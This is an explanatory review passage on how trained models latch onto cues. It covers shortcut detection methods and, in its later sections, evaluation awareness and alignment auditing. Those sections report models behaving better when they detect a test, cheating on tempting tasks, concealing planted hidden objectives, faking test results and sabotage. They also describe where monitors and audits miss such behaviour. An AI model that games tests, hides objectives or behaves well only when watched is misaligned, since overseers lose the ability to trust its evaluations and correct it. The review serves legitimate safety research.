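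The choice of colours also matters. The yellow and red objects in the earlier mazes shared a colour channel, whereas red and blue objects share none. But shared channels can't fully explain the agents' choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. They expected no misgeneralization, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and they could not explain why.

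None of these studies varied object size alone, so the availability explanation is untested. It is consistent with the fitted strengths, in which the cross is stronger than every colour, while the diamond is weaker than red and blue. There may be no general answer to whether agents prefer colour or shape. If so, researchers would have to estimate S again for each new kind of picture or network, using agents they had already trained.

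### Predicting side effects in language models

In *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda published the same month, Brown and Young acknowledge that no one had directly demonstrated this kind of prediction in language models. The closest test so far is by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave, and trained separate copies of four base models on one value each. They then measured how this changed the copies' support for the other values in scenarios where two values conflicted.

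The researchers then tried to predict those changes from how similar the values were. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the base model's internal activity when it processed responses that supported or opposed each value, and reached 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second value more than training on the second affects the first.

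Unlike S, these similarities don't have to be fitted to models that have already been trained. But 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the predictions covered only training on one value at a time, so they don't show whether an earlier stage changes the effect of a later one.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models whose differences in behavior came entirely from the earlier stage of training. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of easy multiple-choice science questions and trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions with label A and refuses those with label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response starts with the character's name, so researchers can see which one the model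 is imitating.

After this training, the model chose each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model then chose Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions with label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

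Each character appears half the time, so one would expect accuracy to double. The paper attributes the discrepancy to testing the model on its single most likely response, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In a preliminary test, sampling responses at random raised accuracy on label A from 0.30 to 0.60.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changed how often the model used each policy and left the policies themselves largely unchanged. They analysed an idealised model in which policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward of rᵢ in training. Each weight depends on an adjustable score, which changes at this rate:

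rate of change = wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward of the mixture)

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and earn 0.6 and 0 on label A, the average is 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The researchers proved that the weight of any policy that earns less than the best one eventually falls to zero. They also proved that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight gains on the other. Training history can therefore determine which of two policies gains weight relative to the other, even when both currently earn the same reward.

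The effect did not depend on the small model, the refusals or the labels:

| Version | Accuracy on the kind of question used in reinforcement learning | Accuracy on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Larger model, Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Characters give wrong answers instead of refusing | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two sets of questions instead of two labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
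| English or Chinese reasoning instead of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the last version, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The reward depended only on the final answer, but the policy that reasoned in Chinese scored higher. The share of responses with Chinese reasoning therefore rose from 40% to 95% on questions left out of reinforcement learning.

### What a constructed case can prove

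Training can improve a model's answers to a set of questions under one label while harming its answers to the same questions under another, as the constructed case of Alice and Bob shows. Lost knowledge can't explain the harm, since the model still answers the questions when they have label A.

But the researchers put both policies into the model themselves, including the refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a mixture. The accidental triggers in Tülu 3 show that ordinary post-training can tie behaviour to irrelevant features of a prompt, but not that it creates complete rival policies for later training to choose between.

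The construction also limits what later training can achieve. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with the years 2024 to 2027 and trained a model on three policies. Each policy answered questions up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy dominant, and further training on 2026 questions made the 2026 policy dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions, which all three policies refused, stayed at zero throughout.

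The researchers use this to illustrate how a model could keep failing on new tasks even if developers regularly retrained it on recent ones. However, none of the three policies answered 2027 questions, so there was no better policy for the reward to select. For a real model that behaved this way, one remedy the researchers suggest is to reduce the date information in its training prompts.

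## Can tests before release show that a model follows a cue?

A developer who tested the Alice-and-Bob model only on questions with label A would have seen an improvement and missed the failure on label B. Ordinary test sets with few conflict cases can hide cue-following in the same way.

### Why a random test misses it

If 1 item in 1,000 is a conflict case, a random test of 1,000 items has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing none. A developer would need about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of including at least one conflict case, and about 100,000 to expect a hundred.

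A single conflict case in a 1,000-item test hardly helps show whether a model follows the cue. Suppose two models both get 95% of ordinary items right, but one also gets 95% of conflict cases right while the other follows the cue and gets them all wrong. Their expected overall scores are 95.0% and 94.9%. Chance typically moves a score on this test by about 0.7 percentage points, so the overall scores can't distinguish the models. On 100 deliberately collected conflict cases, the models would score about 95% and 0%.

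### What testers need to know beforehand

A *partial-input baseline* is a model that sees too little of each input to do the task as intended. Gururangan and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier on hypotheses without their premises. The tester has to know which part of the input the task requires, but doesn't have to know what the cue is. A high score shows that the data contain a cue, but not that a model with the full input uses it. A low score doesn't rule out a cue, because some cues depend on the part of the input that was removed. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis, for instance, can't detect word overlap between the hypothesis and the premise.

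Testers who already suspect a particular cue can collect or write conflict cases, as McCoy and colleagues did for word overlap with their test set, HANS. A model may score low on such a set because it follows the cue or because the sentences are unfamiliar in some other way.

A *counterfactual edit* reduces this problem. The tester adds or removes the cue in an item without changing the correct answer, then compares the model's answers to the two versions. For example, the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts the premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks. A tester could change the hypothesis to "A woman is giving all her sticks away for free", which still contradicts the premise but has no negation. If the model becomes less confident that this is a contradiction, the negation probably contributed to its earlier confidence. The tester must know the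 cue and be able to remove it without changing anything else that matters.

The writer of a *contrast set* makes a small change to a test example that alters the correct answer. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge" but not "The judge paid the actor". Both hypotheses contain the same words, so a model that relies on word overlap gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong. The writer has to understand the task well but doesn't need to have thought of word overlap.

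Measuring worst-group accuracy requires a record of which test items contain the cue. CivilComments, a collection of online comments, is labeled for mentions of eight identity groups, such as Muslims or women. Splitting the comments that mention each identity into toxic and harmless ones gives 16 groups. One model trained on these comments averaged 92.6% accuracy but scored 59.0% on its worst group. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it might explain a smaller one. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on all 16 groups and each had 50 test comments, the lowest of the 16 scores would still average about 82%.

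Some methods look for conflict cases without requiring testers to know the cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes several that train a deliberately weak or heavily restricted network, on the assumption that it will learn only the easy features. The items it gets wrong are then likely conflict cases. These methods depend on the cue being easier to learn than the target and on the data containing some conflict cases. The watermarks that Marty and colleagues studied would not meet the first condition, because they were harder to learn than the digits' shapes.

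### From a correlation to a cue the model uses

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combined several of these methods and had a language model propose the cues:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes recurring patterns. It writes each one as a rule, a line of code that is either true or false of any example.
2. A program applies the rules to 5,000 examples. It keeps a rule if the pattern is associated with a label in one part of the sample and again in a part held back for checking.
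3. The researchers take the examples that have the pattern but a different correct label, which are naturally occurring conflict cases. They check whether the model chooses the associated label more often there than when the pattern is absent.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label hasn't changed.
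5. The researchers compare the probability that the model gives to the associated label before and after each edit. They conclude that the model uses the pattern if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and is unlikely to be chance.

For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Ten remained after the researchers had removed duplicates, faulty rules and weak associations.

The researchers open with the example of the word "never", which they associate with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. In their tables, this figure is for a rule that looks for "never" or any of 20 other negations. About 53% of hypotheses with one of these words were contradictions, or odds of 1.13 to 1. Among other hypotheses, the share works out to about 28%, or odds of 0.40 to 1. The odds ratio is the first of these odds divided by the second. It describes the data, so it would be the same if nobody had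 trained a model on them.

The researchers tested two models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, on the same edited sentences. These are four of the ten patterns:

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift in BERT's probability | Shown to be used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by premise and hypothesis | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | Both |
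| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Both had trained on MultiNLI, so the correlations in the data can't explain the difference. All ten patterns had passed the third step for both models. A change in a model's answer when someone removes a pattern is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses it than choosing the associated label too often when the pattern is present.

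The pattern with the highest odds ratio was the only one that neither model was shown to use. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as an example of a strong correlation that the models ignore, but the evidence for that is thin. Removing the pattern shifted BERT's probability almost as much as removing negations did. The main difference is that the researchers had 27 pairs to compare for the pattern and 421 for negations, and they calculated that a test with 27 pairs had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

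The edits are another source of error. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 edits to MultiNLI examples had kept the correct answer, counting borderline cases as failures. If a model's probability correctly fell by 80 points on the other 10%, the average would fall by 8 points without any cue-following, which is about the measured effect of negation. Flawed edits are a less likely explanation for the difference between BERT and RoBERTa, which were tested on the same edits. When a sentence contained several patterns, the edits removed them together, so the shift for each pattern is an upper limit on its own effect.

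To check the method, the researchers applied it to film reviews, where the task is to decide whether the writer liked the film. Words such as "superb" had odds ratios of around 5. The researchers could test 13 patterns on two datasets, and BERT used none of them by their criterion, with average shifts under 1 percentage point. This is the desired result, since a review that is still enthusiastic without the word "superb" should still count as positive. The result comes from a single training run of one model, but it shows that the method doesn't flag every strong correlation.

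On CivilComments, all ten patterns passed for both models. Six contained terms for identity groups, and together they covered six of the eight hand-labelled groups, all except men and women. The largest shift, about 66 points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot". An insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide whether such a word is a cue or part of the target.

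The patterns also helped repair the models. The researchers trained BERT alongside a simple model that saw only the MultiNLI patterns, to discourage BERT from relying on them. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. For CivilComments, they retrained the last layer of each model on comments in which each pattern was equally common under both labels. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier repair that used people's identity labels had reached 70.1% on the worst group.

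The method can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes most cues of topic or style. It also requires training examples and the model's probabilities, and outside testers of a commercial model often have neither. SURF needs only the model's answers, but its users have to describe the failure they are looking for.

### Testing on data from somewhere else

Many researchers test a model on a dataset from another source without naming any cues, hoping that cues from the training data won't work there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether this is true for models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage, in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*

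The researchers compared models that had all been trained on a dataset called SQuAD. They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and again by how much each model relied on five known shortcuts. One shortcut is to choose an answer close to words that also appear in the question. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's held-out questions into those a shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and calculated how much lower each model's accuracy was on the second group.

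They then compared the rankings using a rank correlation. They also trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts:

| Dataset | As a test: correlation with the shortcut ranking | As training data: relative fall in accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 3.2% |
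| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

A correlation of 0.70 means that the two rankings agree about which of two models is better in 85% of pairs. At 0.09 they agree in about 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A developer looking for the model least reliant on shortcuts would therefore have done better with SQuAD's ordinary test questions than with SearchQA or NaturalQuestions. NewsQA's ranking agreed well overall, but the model that scored best on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could still rely on shortcuts 23% more than the most robust model.

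One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD did. A model that uses a shortcut can score better on a new dataset if the shortcut also works there. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was the best of the tests and one of the worst datasets to train on. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are poor tests because their passages have unusual formatting, so they mainly measure how well a model handles that formatting.

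The study covers one task and a small set of models. The SQuAD result may also look better than it should, because the researchers measured reliance on shortcuts using SQuAD questions. Still, the results show that a good score on unfamiliar data doesn't establish that a model has stopped following a cue. The tester also has to know whether the cue still works in that data.

### Signs of a test as a cue

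These methods all assume that a model treats a test item as it would treat the same item in real use. Language models can often tell the two apart, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. If a model has learned to behave well when it sees signs of a test, those signs are the cue, and the conflict cases are real tasks without them. Tests that show these signs contain no such cases, so adding more of them can't reveal the problem.

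Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, they showed the models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. Similarly, IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor.

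Li and colleagues found that cues had affected the measurement too. Every model judged records written by Claude models more likely to come from real use. In a controlled comparison, the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in the judgements, when it should have accounted for none. The mix of records may also have helped the models, because coding and other tool-using sessions made up 44% of the records from real use but only 24% of those from tests. A judge that used only this difference would get an AUC of about 0.60.

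The signs models use seem to change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models to explain their judgements. In models with under 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons given were formatting or artificial-looking details, such as multiple-choice options or invented names. Near 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, and the models more often recognised a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. The models' stated reasons may differ from what influenced their judgements.

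### How the habit can arise in training

A model can learn to look for tests without being trained to do so. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written with Apollo Research, examines a stage of reinforcement learning for the reasoning model o3 that came before any safety training. *Metagaming* means reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task when the task doesn't mention it. Over this stage, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. In tests of ability the share stayed at zero, so the model wasn't just saying this on every task.

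Metagaming may have increased because thinking about the grader often helps to earn a reward. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also grew in a scenario where reasoning length stayed about the same.

Metagaming didn't reliably make the model behave better, so a model that recognises a test can still fail it. In many of the alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned actions rose during this stage or stayed about as high as before. Sometimes the model thought about what the test rewarded and reached the wrong conclusion.

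Later safety training had mixed effects. In a scenario about an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of responses. In one about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether these larger drops meant that the model had learned to act well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

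If a model's good behaviour depends on believing that someone is watching, it may behave badly in real use when it believes nobody is. OpenAI found a small amount of metagaming in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's responses and 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations. These figures include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

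A counterfactual edit can test this directly by adding a sign of testing to a task and changing nothing else. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The edit added one sentence to the start of the prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it.

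A developer who tested both models with the sentence would have concluded that cheating had fallen from 53% to 7%. Without the sentence, it fell from 57% to 34%. Even 34% may not be the rate in real use, since the model could have recognised the task as a test without the sentence. The sentence might also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted. These results come from a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect.

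Other evidence is mixed. Ram Bharadwaj summarises work by Goodfire and AISI which found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Results for one ability or model are therefore weak evidence about another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

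Developers don't always report how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tools linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% or less for three other recent models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

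Testers can try to remove the signs that a model is being tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered whether they were being tested much less often there than in Petri, the open-source testing tool AISI used to build it. But testers can remove only the signs that somebody has thought of, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

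The remaining option is to watch the model in limited real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model internally saw new kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The earlier evaluations may not have included the situations that produced these failures, so the failures aren't evidence that the model had recognised it was being tested. OpenAI's work on metagaming notes that developers can build new tests only from the failures they catch, so repeating this process may favour a model that misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught.

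## Can looking inside a model show which cue it uses?

Testers who edit a model's inputs usually need some idea of which cue to edit, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in real use. Researchers have therefore also looked for cues in a model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates between input and answer. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

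### The horse classifier and the source tag

An *attribution map* colours each part of an input according to how much it contributed to the model's answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues made such maps in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's score for a category and works backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the original score. If the score for "horse" is 10 and the pixels in one corner receive 7 of it, that corner accounts for most of the score.

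The researchers compared two classifiers that both did well on horses in a standard test. For a deep neural network, the map highlighted the horse and its rider. For an older type of classifier, it highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection of 9,963 images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

They then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, but hardly affected the neural network. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence that the older classifier used the tag than the map, which only suggested it.

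Reading maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to group similar maps automatically. They found four groups for the older classifier's horse pictures. The classifier focused on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other signs of riding in another, and on the source tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures.

The grouping also revealed a cue used by the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps by hand. The network accepted only square images, so they had padded the edges of non-square ones. In aeroplane images, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers.

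### Do the maps reveal a cue nobody suspects?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested post hoc explanations on image classifiers they had trained to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to an image switched its answer to the associated category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

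For pictures with the tag, the researchers measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means that two maps are identical, while unrelated natural images score below 0.005. These are the results for two of the four methods they tested:

| Method and classifier | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient, faulty classifier | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
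| Simple gradient, sound classifier | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Guided backpropagation, faulty classifier | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation, sound classifier | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the classifier used it. On dog photographs, the simple gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely for the sound classifier than for the faulty one. A tester who saw only one of these maps could easily reject a sound classifier. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

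A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at pictures without it, so no map could highlight it. On those pictures, three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the faulty and sound classifiers. But a tester couldn't tell from the difference alone what caused it, and normally wouldn't have a sound classifier for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw one of three kinds of explanation, and others saw only the classifier's answers. Among people who had no warning about possible cues, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier.

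Warning people what sort of problem to look for helped only when the explanation scored the importance of named concepts. With the warning and these scores, people gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 2. With attribution maps, the median stayed at 3 despite the warning.

These results concern image classifiers and a few methods, and researchers have disputed how general they are. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

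### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. For example, researchers might record the activations for 1,000 X-rays, half of them with a hospital tag, and train the probe to tell which X-rays have the tag. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the tag, but the network may not use that information in its answers. The concept scores in the study by Adebayo and colleagues therefore also measure how much the network's answer changes when the activations that correspond to the concept change. These scores detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but missed the blur. They also work only for concepts that the tester has listed. When the researchers left the cue off the list, the scores for the remaining concepts did not distinguish the faulty classifiers from the sound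 ones.

A *sparse autoencoder* produces its own list of candidate concepts. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few *features*, chosen from a much larger collection:

activations = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + constant + error

Each v is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f indicates how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing the activations accurately while keeping most of the f values at zero. Researchers work out what each feature means only after training, by looking at the texts in which it is strongest and the words it makes more likely. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders with 64 features for every number in the activations. The error still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, so a cue could be in the part that the features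 don't capture.

### Removing a classifier's use of gender

Marks and colleagues tested whether features could help repair a classifier when the training data contained no conflict cases. They trained a classifier built on a small language model to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

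To find out which features mattered, the researchers estimated how much setting each one to zero would change the classifier's performance. This left 67 features to examine by hand. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero.

The researchers tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The middle column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means that gender made no overall difference:

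| Classifier | Correct profession | Matched gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although gender always predicted profession in its own training examples. The researchers supplied the missing information by judging what should matter. Removing individual neurons, which the researchers couldn't interpret, worked much less well. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

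The experiment was easier than a real audit because the researchers had built the data themselves and knew that gender was the cue. The classifier was also small enough for a person to check every important feature. A counterfactual edit, such as changing "she" to "he", could also have exposed a cue they already suspected, but inspecting features might reveal one that nobody suspected. The experiment didn't test this with people who were unaware of the cue.

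### Editing what a maze agent responds to

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) also edited the activations of one of the maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. The researchers tested the agent in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and the corner eventually separated. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it was not simply heading for the corner. It was more likely to go for cheese that looked close in the picture, even after the researchers accounted for how many steps away it was.

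About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers found 11 grids in which high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these grids, they replaced them with the ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes separated changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The grids therefore affected the agent mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

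The researchers then raised one number in one grid, changing only one of 32,768 activations. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went towards the place matching the edited number. It was harder to send the agent to places far from its usual path to the top right. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. The network must therefore have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

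An agent with only a habit of moving up and right would not change its destination this way. But the agent might still choose each move directly from its internal record of where the cheese is, so the result doesn't show that it plans.

The 11 grids represent the intended target, the cheese. The researchers did not find an equally clear representation of the cue, the corner, but they did find a pattern of activations that sent the agent to the corner more often when they added it. Subtracting this pattern did not make the agent go there less often. Subtracting the corresponding pattern for the cheese made the agent less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

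### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Auditors face a harder test when they must find a fault without knowing what it is. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model with a hidden fault and other people try to discover it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to please a reward model that had known biases, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

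People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

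In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to the agent's success. But Anthropic had developed the agent using the same game, so the success rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

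Anthropic also built an agent that looked for worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations with a model. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person still had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

AuditBench provides a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a bias towards Russia's interests, in 56 models. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of a run. A run succeeded if any of the guesses was right:

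| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, with prompts from a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper | 51.6% |
| Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

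The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, because the auditor used them too rarely or used them badly. The three best tools all worked without access to activations.

Tools that used activations helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the average with these tools was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below that of ordinary chat. A tool's usefulness therefore depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, and nobody knows which kind of training best represents the faults of future models.

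One of the planted behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation. In the easiest model with this behaviour, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor found it in 8 runs, because the autoencoder revealed features about regulation and criticism of government that gave the auditor a topic to ask about. But two of the tools that didn't use activations succeeded in 15 runs.

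Finding a relevant feature didn't always lead the auditor to the behaviour. In a model that faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test results, the autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Shifting activations towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

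Planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that emerge during ordinary training, because narrow training tends to leave a small, readable change in the network. Some planted behaviours are also easier to find than others. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that audits before release could catch a model trained to sabotage the company, but that model's sabotage was overt.

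### Translating activations into text

A newer approach is to have a language model describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe a set of activations and the other to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which is difficult if the description leaves out something important.

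The researchers used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model represented a situation as an evaluation but did not mention this in its response, and other methods supported the finding. A tester who relies on the model's written reasoning would miss such cases. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, auditors who had the method's descriptions did better than those without them, and could succeed without access to the training data. However, the method's training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a plausible description may still be wrong.

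Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts, but it now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so testers who read only a model's answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods that monitor activations directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from complete explanations in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

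### Cues that one approach finds and the other misses

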